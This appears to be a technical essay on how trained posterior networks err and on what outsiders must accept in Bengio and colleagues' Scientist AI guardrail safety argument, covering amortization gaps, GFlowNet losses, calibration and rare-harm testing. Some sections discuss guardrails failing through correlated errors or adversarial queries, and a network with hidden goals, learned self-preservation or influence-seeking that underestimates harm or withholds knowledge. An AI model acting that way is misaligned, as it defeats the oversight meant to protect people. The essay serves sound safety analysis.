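A problem with a known answer shows how these errors arise. An unknown quantity θ has the prior N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A measurement x is θ plus independent noise with the same distribution. Bayes' rule gives the posterior N(x/2, 1/2), so a measurement of 4 gives a best estimate of 2. Suppose a trained network returns N(0.45x, 1/2) instead. Its variance is right, but its mean is 10% too small.

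Some errors arise because a network can output only certain shapes of distribution. If it always outputs a normal distribution and the exact posterior has two separate peaks, training cannot make them match. In this problem the posterior is normal, so a normal output has the right shape.

Amortized inference can cause errors too, because all queries share one network. A small network might be able to learn the right answer to any single query but have too few weights to answer all of them well. The accuracy it loses by sharing its weights is the amortization gap. In the example, halving x is right for every x, so even a tiny network can avoid this gap. The error is therefore a finite-training error, because the network could have learned to multiply by 0.5 but its training stopped at 0.45.

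A network may also receive queries unlike the ones it trained on. In this problem, more than 99% of measurements lie between −4 and 4, in the training data as well as in use. If someone enters 20, the network returns a mean of 9 instead of 10, an error of 1.4 posterior standard deviations. A more complicated network could return almost anything, because no training example came near 20.

The usual measure of all these errors is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p/q) over values of θ drawn from the exact posterior p, where q is the network's distribution. It is 0 only if p and q are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For two normal distributions that each have variance 1/2, it equals the squared difference between their means. The means here differ by 0.05x, and x² is 2 on average, so the average error is 0.0025 × 2 = 0.005 nats.

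The network can badly misestimate the probability of harm even when its average error is small. Suppose that a θ above 4 means harm, and the measurement is x = 4. The exact posterior probability of harm is 0.0023, but the network's estimate is 0.0009, too low by a factor of about 2.5. This error has little effect on the average because measurements as high as 4 are rare. It is large in relative terms because harm lies in the tail of a normal distribution, where a slight shift in the mean changes the probability by a large factor.

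Pinsker's inequality limits the error in any probability to √(KL/2), where KL is the KL divergence in nats. A divergence of 0.005 nats gives a limit of 5 percentage points, which is too loose for a guardrail that blocks actions at 1%. To guarantee an error below 0.1 percentage points with this inequality, the builder would need a divergence below 0.000002 nats on the specific query, not just on average.

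### A fivefold error in one theory

The rule for calculating a harm bound can magnify a network's error. In the example with three theories about a DNA sequence, missing the mildly toxic theory cut the bound from 2% to 0.1%. A much smaller mistake is enough to do the same, such as giving that theory a fifth of its proper weight while getting the other two right.

| | Inert | Mildly toxic | Highly toxic |
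|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weight | 0.005 | 0.0012 | 0.00015 |
| Network's weight | 0.005 | 0.00024 | 0.00015 |
| Running total of network's weights | 0.005 | 0.00524 | 0.00539 |
| Weight ÷ running total | 1 | 0.046 | 0.028 |
| In the credible set (α = 0.05)? | Yes | No | No |
| Probability of harm | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.3 |

Only the inert theory remains in the credible set, so the bound falls from 2% to 0.1%. The average over all the theories falls only from 1.2% to 1.0%. The bound is more sensitive because a theory is either in the credible set or out of it, and underweighting the excluded theory by a factor of more than about 4.6 removes it.

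The network's error on this query is 0.14 nats. If the network is exact on every other query and this query makes up 1% of the total, its average error is 0.0014 nats, which is lower than in the example with the normal distributions.

### Gaps measured in image models

Early measurements of these errors came from variational autoencoders (VAEs), which model images with two networks. A decoder turns a list of hidden variables z into an image x, and an encoder takes an image and returns an approximate posterior q over the hidden variables that could have produced it. Both networks train by raising the variational bound,

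L[q] = log p(x) − KL(q ‖ exact posterior),

where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to the image. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the encoder's error into two parts. If q* is the best distribution of the permitted shape for one particular image, then

log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q]).

The left-hand side is the KL divergence between q and the exact posterior. The first bracket is the approximation gap, the error left even with the best distribution of that shape. The second bracket is the amortization gap. To measure it, Cremer and colleagues fitted a separate q* to each of 1,000 images (100 for the hardest dataset) and compared the results with the encoder's output. They estimated log p(x) with slow sampling methods.

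The table gives the gaps in nats, for encoders limited to normal distributions with independent variables and for encoders with a more flexible family.

| Dataset | Family | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Normal | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Normal | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Simplified colour photographs (CIFAR) | Normal | 14.75 | 37.47 |
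| | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 |

On the photographs, the flexible family almost removed the approximation gap, but the amortization gap was larger still. The measured amortization gaps also include error from finite training, since an encoder whose training stops early will also fall short of q*.

Making the encoder larger reduced the amortization gap on clothing images from 4.22 to 3.09 nats. But on images it had not trained on, a larger encoder did clearly worse than a smaller one with a flexible family, because it had overfitted to its training images. A builder who measures the gap only on training queries could therefore reduce it there while increasing it on new ones. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) proposes restricting the encoder's capacity so that it works better on new images.

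Later work showed that a bigger network cannot always close the gap. Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, studied networks that infer one hidden variable for each data point. If each hidden variable affects only its own data point, a sufficiently expressive network can match the best fits made separately for each point. In a hidden Markov model, where each hidden state depends on the one before, two identical measurements may need different answers because their neighbours differ, but a network that takes only the measurement as input gives the same answer for both. Margossian and Blei found that for these models the gap remains even if the network takes more of the data as input.

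The alternative is to do more computation for each query. *Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) describes methods that optimise the posterior separately for every data point, and hybrids that start from a network's answer and refine it. Both can reduce the amortization gap substantially, but they are slower than amortized inference. They also leave the approximation gap, because even the best fit is inexact when the chosen family of distributions doesn't include the exact posterior. Another option is to use the extra computation to correct an answer by sampling.

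### What a builder can learn from the training loss

A builder who trains with the variational bound sees L[q] but not log p(x). For the handwritten digits, the average bound was −92.57 and the estimate of log p(x) was −89.80, a difference of 2.77 nats that could not be calculated from the bound alone. The bound can also rise because the decoder has become a better model of the images, even if inference has not improved.

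The bound also penalises some omissions very lightly. Its KL divergence averages over the network's distribution q, not over the exact posterior, so theories to which the network gives zero probability contribute nothing to the average. Dropping the highly toxic DNA theory and rescaling the other two would raise the divergence by only 0.024 nats, and dropping the mildly toxic one instead would raise it by 0.21.

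Neural posterior estimation (NPE) averages over the exact posterior instead. The builder draws θ from the prior, simulates data x from it, and trains the network to give a high probability to the θ that produced x. The loss is the average of −log q(θ|x), which doesn't require calculating the exact posterior. A network that gives zero weight to a possible theory has an infinite expected loss, but the builder will notice only if the simulations include that theory, and they probably won't if its prior is one in a billion.

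The difficulty with this loss is that its lowest value is unknown. It is the sum of two terms:

average loss = average entropy of the exact posterior + average KL divergence.

Entropy measures how uncertain the exact posterior is, and even a perfect network cannot remove that uncertainty. In the example with the normal distributions, the entropy is 1.072 nats for every x, so a perfect network would have a loss of 1.072. The network that multiplies by 0.45 has a loss of 1.077. Without the exact posterior, the builder knows only that the loss is 1.077 and cannot tell whether the remaining error is 0.005 nats or 0.5 nats. But if one network's loss is 0.1 nats lower than another's on the same large test set, the builder can tell that it is about 0.1 nats closer to the exact posterior on average.

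Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) avoid this problem because their lowest possible loss is 0. Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues introduced them in 2021. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step and learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. If the objects are theories and the reward is prior × likelihood, a perfectly trained GFlowNet samples theories from the exact posterior.

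One common loss, trajectory balance, compares the two sides of that proportion along a complete path of steps. For an object x that can arise in only one way, it is

½ (log [Z × P(x) / R(x)])²,

where R(x) is the reward, P(x) is the probability that the network builds x, and Z is the network's estimate of the total reward. (When several paths lead to the same object, a second policy divides the reward among them.) If the loss is 0 on every path, the network samples correctly. Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*, point out that this guarantee requires minimising the loss over all states or paths, and that it is unclear how well GFlowNets perform with limited training.

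In the DNA example, consider the network that gives the mildly toxic theory a fifth of its correct weight, and let its Z be 0.00539, the sum of the three weights it uses. Its loss is exactly 0 on the paths to the inert and highly toxic theories, and about 1.3 on the path to the mildly toxic one. If the training samples never include that path, the builder measures a loss of 0 even though the harm bound is 20 times too low.

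Builders often let a GFlowNet choose its own training samples. This network would generate the mildly toxic theory 4.5% of the time, so a set of 50 samples would miss it about 10% of the time. If the network underweighted the theory by a factor of a million, it would generate it about once in four million samples. The more the network underweights a theory, the less likely its own samples are to expose the mistake. Builders can take samples from elsewhere, but they have to guess which theories the network has missed.

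da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, found that the damage from an imbalance depends on how much of the total flow passes through the faulty step, so networks with the same average loss can differ in accuracy. They also proved that GFlowNets based on a standard kind of graph network cannot represent some target distributions at all. Popular measures of success, such as the number of high-reward objects found, often failed to reflect accuracy. A measure that compares the network with the target on random subsets of objects worked much better, with up to 1,000 times less computation than a full comparison.

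### Overconfidence in scientific simulations

Some of the best evidence on how trained posteriors fail comes from simulation-based inference. Physicists and biologists often have a simulator that produces data from parameters but no usable formula for the likelihood, so they train networks on simulated examples. In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested seven methods on seven problems, ranging from a toy example to finding the masses of colliding black holes. They used between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations, although some combinations required too much computation to run.

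The researchers measured each method's coverage on simulated cases with known true parameters. A method is overconfident if its credible regions contain the true parameters less often than they should. The researchers tested amortized methods, including NPE, on at least 5,000 new cases. They tested methods that fit one posterior at a time on 300, because those methods had to start again for each case.

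Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence tended to be worse with few simulations and with methods that fit one posterior at a time, but running many simulations did not always prevent it. Several of the methods concentrate later simulations on the parameters that seem most plausible so far. Hermans and colleagues suggest that an early mistake could then steer simulations away from the cases that would correct it. A GFlowNet that trains on its own samples can fail in the same way.

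Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently raised coverage, presumably because the networks made different mistakes, which made the average more spread out. Some of these ensembles were still overconfident. The problems had at most three parameters, and the researchers expected similar or worse results with more. They also assumed that every simulator modeled reality perfectly, so the failures they found came from inference alone.

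The tests are several years old and do not cover newer generative methods. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) notes that score-based methods came later, but keeps the original conclusion that perfect posteriors are out of reach and that researchers should concentrate on avoiding overconfidence. For a scientist, an unnecessarily wide region wastes some information, but one that is too narrow may exclude the true value, and a guardrail has even more reason to prefer the wide region.

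Undertrained networks can also overstate uncertainty. In *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation*, Frazier, Kelly and colleagues (2024) used NPE to estimate how many microscopic particles weaken a block of steel. With 1,000 observations and only 1,000 training simulations, the 80% regions were far too wide, containing the true value in 97% of 100 runs. With a million simulations, they contained it in 80%, as they should. Neither the amount of training nor the choice of NPE is enough to predict the direction of the error.

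Frazier and colleagues were more concerned about unusual data. NPE learns an approximation for every dataset the simulator might produce, and few of those may resemble the one a scientist observes. If the observation is in the tail of the distribution, the network has to extrapolate. A guardrail would also have to extrapolate when given a DNA sequence unlike any in its training data, and an AI system that searches for new sequences will keep producing them.

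### Convergence guarantees and their assumptions

Several theorems now describe when training approaches the right posterior. In *Globally Convergent Variational Inference*, McNamara, Loper and Regier (2025) proved that, for any tolerance, there is a training time at which the average loss of a sufficiently wide network trained with NPE is within that tolerance of the best possible loss. Training with the variational bound has no comparable guarantee, because it may end at a local optimum much worse than the best solution.

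The proof applies to a two-layer ReLU network in the limit of infinite width, trained by an idealised, continuous form of gradient descent. The network must output a distribution from an exponential family, such as the normal distributions, and have a positive-definite neural tangent kernel, which roughly means that training can adjust its outputs for different queries independently. In McNamara and colleagues' experiments, networks of ordinary size behaved much as the theorem predicts. But the theorem doesn't give the width or training time needed for a particular problem, and it guarantees convergence only to the best distribution within the chosen family. If the exact posterior has two peaks and every distribution in the family has one, the network will converge to the wrong distribution.

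For GFlowNets, a limit on the loss over every path would bound the network's distance from the exact posterior. If the logarithm in the trajectory balance loss is always within η of 0, every object's probability is within a factor of e^(2η) of the exact one, so an η of 0.05 would keep all errors to about 10%. However, sampling some paths cannot establish that the limit holds for the rest. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) derives bounds from the largest error on any complete path and describes them as "often impractical" for measuring a network's accuracy.

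Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, replaced the largest error with the average loss on the sampled paths. If D is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, their theorem states that

D ≤ c √(2 × K × average loss).

c measures how much the network's distribution over paths differs from the target's, and for trajectory balance it is at most 2. K, a coverage factor, is the largest ratio, across all paths, of a path's share of that difference to its share of the training samples.

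In the DNA example, the network's own samples give an average loss of 0.058. The path to the mildly toxic theory accounts for half of the difference but only 4.5% of the samples, so K is about 11. With c at 0.29, the theorem limits D to 0.33 nats, and the true value is 0.23. If the samples leave out the mildly toxic theory, K is infinite and the theorem gives no limit. Calculating K requires the exact posterior, so a builder cannot calculate it for a real problem. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) reports a related result, that the number of training paths needed grows with the mismatch between the sampling distribution and the target.

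Hu and colleagues also proved how fast training reduces the error. After T steps with suitably shrinking step sizes, the expected value of D is at most

C × ε + C/√T,

apart from a small adjustment to T. C is a constant that depends on the problem. ε measures the imbalance that no small change to the weights can remove. It is 0 if the GFlowNet is a table with a separate entry for every state or path, but nothing guarantees this for a neural network. The proof assumes a smooth loss, a limit on K throughout training, and a lower limit on how strongly useful changes to the weights affect the loss. If the network's own behaviour determines its training samples, they must also not change too quickly. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that all of this needs further verification in practice, especially for neural networks. The Scientist AI argument relies on a convergence assumption of its own.

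Even if every assumption holds and ε is 0, this guarantee improves slowly with training. Reducing the limit on D from 0.005 nats to the 0.000002 needed, by Pinsker's inequality, to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 percentage points would take about six million times as many training steps. Actual training may well be faster, since the theorem gives only an upper limit, but an outsider would have no proof that it was.

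## What does the Scientist AI argument ask outsiders to accept?

In their safety argument for Scientist AI, published in June 2026 and revised in July, Bengio and colleagues argue that the network's errors are very unlikely to form a dangerous pattern. The argument does not depend on a calculated limit on those errors. Their concern is implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. A network that imitates human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and one trained on people's approval may learn to influence them. A guardrail with a hidden goal could underestimate the harm of exactly the actions that serve that goal.

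LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the argument, says the chance that training produces a dangerous system is "extremely small" under stated conditions, but that this is "not an absolute guarantee". An outsider therefore has to judge those conditions.

### From raw text to a blocked answer

Before training, a program sorts the text into two kinds of record in a process called contextualization. Measurements, proven statements and the outputs of computations become factual observations. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a certain source said something at a certain time. For example, a Flat Earth Society claim that the Earth is accelerating upwards enters the dataset only as the fact that the society made the claim.

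The Predictor, Q, trains on these records to approximate the exact posterior, Pₙ, where n is the number of records. A second network, the Explainer, proposes latent statements, which are claims that might explain a record but whose truth nobody has observed. If a chemist wrote that a DNA sequence is harmless, the Explainer must include "the sequence is harmless" among its proposals, and Q must give that statement a probability. This is meant to train Q to estimate whether claims are true instead of repeating them. When the system is used, it can average Q's predictions over several sets of latent statements.

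The guardrail uses Q to estimate the probability of H, an event the designers have labelled harmful, with and without releasing an answer. It withholds the answer if release would raise the log-odds of H, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a threshold α or more. In LawZero's toxin example, the probability of harm from release was 30%. If it were 1% without release, the log-odds would rise from −4.60 to −0.85, an increase of 3.75. For rare events this rule measures relative change, so a rise from one in a million to ten in a million counts about as much as a rise from 1% to 9%. Because α does not limit the probability itself, it does not assure an outsider that the probability of harm will stay below 1%.

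### The bound

A Predictor is dangerous, in the paper's sense, if its answers over a whole deployment would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit called A_safe, compared with never answering, even though its own guardrail screens them. The probabilities in this definition come from Pₙ, not from the real world. The main theorem says that at every step of training,

probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

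The probability is over the randomness in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Bengio and colleagues define the two factors by sorting all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are random. C_bad limits how many times larger training can make the share of dangerous Predictors within a band.

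The bands are necessary because dangerous networks could be rare among random networks and still be a likely result of training. Random networks almost never forecast the weather well, yet training routinely produces networks that do, because the loss rewards accuracy. Bengio and colleagues argue that the loss doesn't reward danger, so training should do little to favour dangerous networks over others with equal loss.

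Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Loss band | Dangerous with random weights | Dangerous after training | Increase | Share of training runs that end here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in 10 million | 2 in 10 million | 2-fold | 10% |
| Medium | 4 in 10 million | 20 in 10 million | 5-fold | 30% |
| Low | 2 in 10 million | 40 in 10 million | 20-fold | 60% |

R_shell is 4 in 10 million and C_bad is 20, so the bound is 8 in a million. The actual probability, averaged over the training runs, is about 3 in a million.

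The proof is just as short. In every band, the share after training is at most C_bad times the initial share, which is at most R_shell, and an average over bands cannot exceed the largest value. Bengio and colleagues call the theorem algebraic once one grants the limit on C_bad. But the formal condition requires only that C_bad be finite, so an outsider can verify the theorem in minutes without learning anything about the risk. If C_bad were 10 million in this example, the bound would be 4, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

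### Can anyone measure the two factors?

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither factor can be computed directly in practice. They propose training many networks from independent random starts and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would only weakly support it. Even if 3,000 randomly sampled networks included no dangerous ones, that would show, with 95% confidence, only that the share of dangerous networks is below about 1 in 1,000.

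The right sample is also hard to obtain. R_shell concerns random networks in every band, including the low-loss bands that training reaches, and random weights almost never produce a network with a loss that low. Bengio and colleagues suggest that statistical physics methods for sampling rare states might help. Even then, testers would need Pₙ to classify a network as dangerous, so they would have to use some stand-in for danger.

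The proposed test for C_bad checks whether any information available to the training process, such as the gradients, predicts which of several equally accurate networks are dangerous. If it does, training could be favouring the dangerous ones by accident. This test, too, needs a stand-in for danger.

### One mistake or ten thousand

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users, each over 100 critical turns. Its guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of the networks in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer the number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

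But a network's errors can easily have a common cause. If it wrongly believes that flattery never hurts anyone, it may misjudge every one of those turns. If 1% of the networks in a band held that belief and it was enough to cause the harm, R_shell would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues reply that the loss would penalise such a belief because it would clash with much of what the network has learned. This is plausible for a belief that affects many ordinary predictions, but less so for one that matters mainly to the guardrail.

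The guardrail could also fail because the network has not yet learned that its answers affect the world. The network would then give H the same probability whether or not an answer is released, so the increase would be zero and the guardrail would block nothing. This is harmless while the network knows no chemistry, but it might learn chemistry before it learns that its answers have effects. The paper discourages that order of learning by requiring training to give some minimum weight to questions about harm. But if those questions have 1% of the weight, an average loss of 0.1 on them adds only 0.001 to the total.

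An appendix gives a formula that shows how much depends on unknown quantities. Suppose a network's errors can vary in d independent directions, of which m matter for the harm. On average, those m directions contain a share m/d of the total squared error. Danger requires a larger share, v. If errors are equally likely to point in any direction, the probability of a share that large is at most exp(−(d/2) × D), where

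D = v ln(v ÷ m/d) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v) ÷ (1 − m/d)).

The full bound multiplies this by corrections for uneven initialisation, for the number of error patterns that could cause harm, and for what training reveals about danger. Bengio and colleagues expect the logarithms of the last two corrections to be roughly proportional to m. The table is based on the assumptions that initialisation is even and both logarithms equal m, with d set at 1 million and m at 10,000.

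| Share of error needed for danger (v) | (d/2) × D | Logarithm of the bound | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,957 | 20,000 − 1,957 = 18,043 | Far above 1, so useless |
| 10% | 72,240 | 20,000 − 72,240 = −52,240 | Below 10⁻²²⁰⁰⁰ |

The protection the formula predicts can therefore be zero or overwhelming, depending on one number that the paper doesn't estimate for any real network. Bengio and colleagues also warn that harmful errors may not be rare if they lie in directions where a network can change a lot without changing its loss.

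### The premises

Some of the premises are open to inspection or testing, but each of them contains something that an outsider has to accept on argument.

| Premise | Open to inspection | Open to testing | Accepted on argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, neutral prior | Its definition | No | That it includes the truth |
| Informative dataset | The records | No | That they are sufficient |
| Correct contextualization | A sample of labels | Whether Q separates claims from facts | That errors are rare enough |
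| Q approaches Pₙ in use | No | Partly, where outcomes are known | That it is close on other queries |
| Consequence-invariant training | Code and training records | Hardly | That the formal symmetry holds |
| Small R_shell and C_bad | No | Tests can refute but not confirm | That both are small |
| A guardrail using Pₙ would be safe | The threshold | No | That small risks don't add up |

**The prior and the data.** The prior must give some weight to every candidate causal theory, and at least one theory must be correct. Bengio and colleagues point out that language, mathematics and code of unlimited length can express every known scientific model. This supports the claim that a correct theory gets some weight, but not that it gets enough to affect the estimates. An outsider could read the definition of a prior that favours short theories, but a theory's length depends on the language it is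 written in, so a builder could raise a theory's prior by adding a short name for it to the language. The paper leaves deliberately rigged priors and datasets out of scope.

The data must become fully informative as their quantity grows without limit, which no finite dataset can confirm. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the raw training text would be the same as for current language models, so an outsider could read only a tiny sample.

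The paper states what **contextualization** must achieve but does not supply a finished algorithm. Even what counts as a fact is unclear. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, but says that only direct measurements, outputs of executed code and proven mathematical results enter the data in factual form. The statement about smoking is none of these. An outsider would need the rule for labeling facts and a sample of its results. In a dataset of a billion records, an error rate of one in a thousand could label a million claims as facts by mistake.

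**Convergence.** Under Assumption 4.13, the share of deployment queries on which Q is far from Pₙ goes to zero as training continues, even as the threshold for "far" shrinks. It sets no rate for this convergence. Most of the accuracy argument follows from this assumption. For example, Bengio and colleagues prove that unjustified confidence becomes rare, such as cases where Q gives harm a probability below 1% and Pₙ gives it more than 2%. The proof is that Q and Pₙ then differ by more than one percentage point, which becomes rare by assumption.

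They reply to worries about approximation error by saying that the guardrail can leave a margin. If Q is within 0.4 percentage points of Pₙ, an estimate below 0.6% ensures that Pₙ is below 1%. They leave calculating the margin to future work, and they accept that a network with finite training may be overconfident on rare queries.

A simpler result in an appendix requires no bound on C_bad, but it holds only in the limit of infinite training. If Q converges to Pₙ, the risk from Q's guarded answers converges to the risk from guarded answers based on Pₙ.

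**Consequence-invariant training** must not reward a Predictor for the effects of its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results and choosing between versions by how well they did after deployment. An outsider can look for such rewards in the code, but also needs evidence that the builder ran that code and followed the same rule when choosing the final version.

The formal version of this premise is harder to check. It requires that when future outcomes the prior treats as equally likely are swapped, training treats a Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and published forecasts influence whether it moves up or down. Swapping up and down rules out a Predictor that steers the counter to +5 from both sides, but not one that steers it to 0, because the swap leaves 0 in place. Bengio and colleagues call the formal requirement "difficult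 to test or certify from black-box behavior", and exactly how it relates to the inspectable rule is still an open question.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee also requires training from scratch. Today's language models have already learned from rewards, so fine-tuning one on contextualized data might make it more honest but would lose the mathematical guarantee. He expects early prototypes will probably not meet the conditions.

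**A safe guardrail under Pₙ.** Each answer may pass the guardrail while the total risk grows. If 50 answers each raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.1 and the increases added up, its probability would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5%. The paper's argument requires somebody to establish how the risks combine in the specific deployment.

### What the argument leaves out

The argument is about harms that need many errors or very large ones, but a single wrong estimate could lead a laboratory to make a dangerous DNA sequence. The theorem would still hold for that harm, but R_shell would no longer be tiny. At the 1% error rate from the chatbot example, it would be about 1%. LawZero says the argument does not by itself cover "one-off honest mistakes" or deliberate misuse.

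The argument also doesn't settle whether Pₙ assigns enough probability to the hazard. A Predictor that matches Pₙ perfectly can count as safe even if Pₙ assigns too little probability to the real danger, such as recombination with a common virus. The argument also doesn't cover adversarial queries, interacting Predictors, agents built on top of a Predictor, or corrections for finite data and computation.

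The exclusion of adversarial queries matters because LawZero first plans to use the Scientist AI to guard AI agents that other companies have trained. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a fully adversarial case is "hopeless" because there will always be a way around any guardrail. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, but that is a later stage of the research.

In response to doubts about approximation, Bengio and colleagues argue that errors may call for more caution but do not give a network a reason to influence events. This answers the fear of hidden goals well, but it doesn't help someone harmed by an ordinary error.

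*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an independent forum essay criticising the 2025 proposal, argues that a system cannot work out the correct causal theory from observations without causal assumptions or actions of its own. The Predictor can partly overcome this by learning from records of other people's experiments. If those records fit several causal theories, an accurate posterior would keep them all, and the guardrail could block more actions. The essay also warns that an answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an agent. The guardrail is meant to block such answers, but it can do so only if Q rates them as dangerous.

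A reader commenting on Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper argued that a system with no hidden goal could still act as if it had persistent goals wherever its world model is wrong. The false belief about flattery would have this effect because it would push many conversations in the same direction.

### Explanations as audit evidence

The Explainer gives an outsider something to read. Suppose the system reports a 0.8% probability of harm for the DNA sequence, with these latent statements (the numbers are invented):

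| Statement | Q's probability |
|---|---|
| The product binds to human cells | 10% |
| Harm, if it binds | 6% |
| Harm, if it does not bind | 0.2% |

The outsider can check much more than if they were given only the final probability. They can confirm that 0.1 × 0.06 + 0.9 × 0.002 is about 0.8%. They can also rephrase or translate the statements, ask about their opposites, and see whether the probabilities remain consistent. A biologist might object to the 10% figure.

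But consistent numbers can still be wrong. If the exact posterior probability of binding is 50%, the probability of harm is 3.1%, and an outsider can't tell this from the sum in the table. Bengio and colleagues argue that a false explanation can't be plausible at every step and harmful in its conclusion "for free", because the training loss penalises its errors. The outsider doesn't see that penalty and has only Q's output as evidence for each probability.

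Explanations can also be incomplete. The table omits recombination with a virus, so the outsider would have to think of it independently. Because the Explainer samples its statements, an explanation that appears in 1% of samples has about a 60% chance of not appearing in any of 50 samples. The system can also answer without the Explainer, which leaves no explanation to audit.

An audit could reveal a hidden goal if the network can express it in words. Bengio and colleagues expect explanations involving a scheming agent to appear in the samples. They argue that a goal that stayed out of the samples would have to cause coordinated errors, which their bound makes unlikely. They concede that the network may hold beliefs it cannot express. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge), Bengio claims that the system may withhold knowledge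 but won't lie. For a guardrail, withholding can be as harmful as lying if the omitted knowledge is the reason to block the sequence.

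## Can observed outcomes show that an estimator is right?

An outsider who cannot follow how a network reached its estimates can still compare them with what happens. A well-calibrated record is strong evidence that the estimates are right for common outcomes, but much weaker evidence that they are right for rare harm or for any single DNA sequence.

Comparing the estimates with observed outcomes also tests how well they predict events, but it doesn't measure how far they are from the exact posterior. That requires other methods, such as simulated cases with known answers.

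### Scoring a probability

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for harm, 0 for no harm), averaged over all cases, so lower is better. An estimate of 0.2 scores 0.64 if the sequence causes harm and 0.04 if it doesn't.

The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. If the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

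q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term on the right depends on p, and it is smallest when p = q. Without the squares, the expected score would be q + p(1 − 2q), and for any q below one half the best choice of p would be 0. Training a guardrail on that score would reward it for reporting every small risk as zero.

In 1973 Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, a method that *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies to AI forecasts:

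Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so 0 means perfect calibration. Resolution is higher when the estimator separates dangerous cases from safe ones. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, which is how common harm is overall. Here are three estimators for a world in which one sequence in 200 is dangerous:

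| Estimates | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% for every sequence | 0 | 0 | 0.004975 |
| 0% for every sequence | 0.000025 | 0 | 0.005000 |
| 20% for one sequence in 50, 0.1% for the rest | about 0 | 0.000776 | 0.004199 |

Always stating the base rate gives perfect calibration but no resolution, so only the last estimator would be useful to a laboratory. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026) warns against reading the score on its own because it depends so much on the base rate. The skill score measures how much an estimator improves on the score for always stating the base rate, and the last estimator's improvement is about 16%.

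The estimator that always gives 0% scores only 0.5% worse than the one that always gives the base rate. The logarithmic score, which is −ln of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper and penalises such mistakes much more heavily. An estimate of 0.001% for every sequence would have an average logarithmic score 83% worse than the base rate's. With an estimate of 0%, the score would become infinite as soon as any harm occurred.

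Many studies of AI systems report the expected calibration error instead. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes the calculation, which sorts the estimates into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and averages the gaps between estimates and frequencies across the bins. This measure can also hide errors about rare harm. If a network's estimate is 0.1% for every sequence and 1% of them are harmful, its calibration error is 0.009, which looks excellent, although harm is ten times as common as estimated.

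### Three million trials

Suppose a guardrail approves n actions and none of them causes harm. If each had a probability p of causing harm, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons when they have data on more than 30 patients. At this confidence, a surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can rule out only a death rate above 1%.

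| Limit on the probability of harm | Harmless trials needed | Time at ten sequences a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1 month |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | about 820 years |

Even a system that meets the limit will often fail the test. If its true risk is one in two million, it has a 22% chance of completing three million trials without harm. To have a 90% chance of passing, its risk would have to be about one-thirtieth of the limit. After one harmful trial, the builder would need about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same limit.

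The trials must also be independent and come from the same conditions as later use. A common cause, such as a mistaken belief about one family of viruses, can make many trials fail together, and an AI system that searches for new kinds of sequences keeps changing the conditions. Somebody has to find out whether each action caused harm, which could take years for a slow-acting toxin. Nobody learns whether a blocked sequence would have been harmful, so a guardrail's record covers only the actions it allowed.

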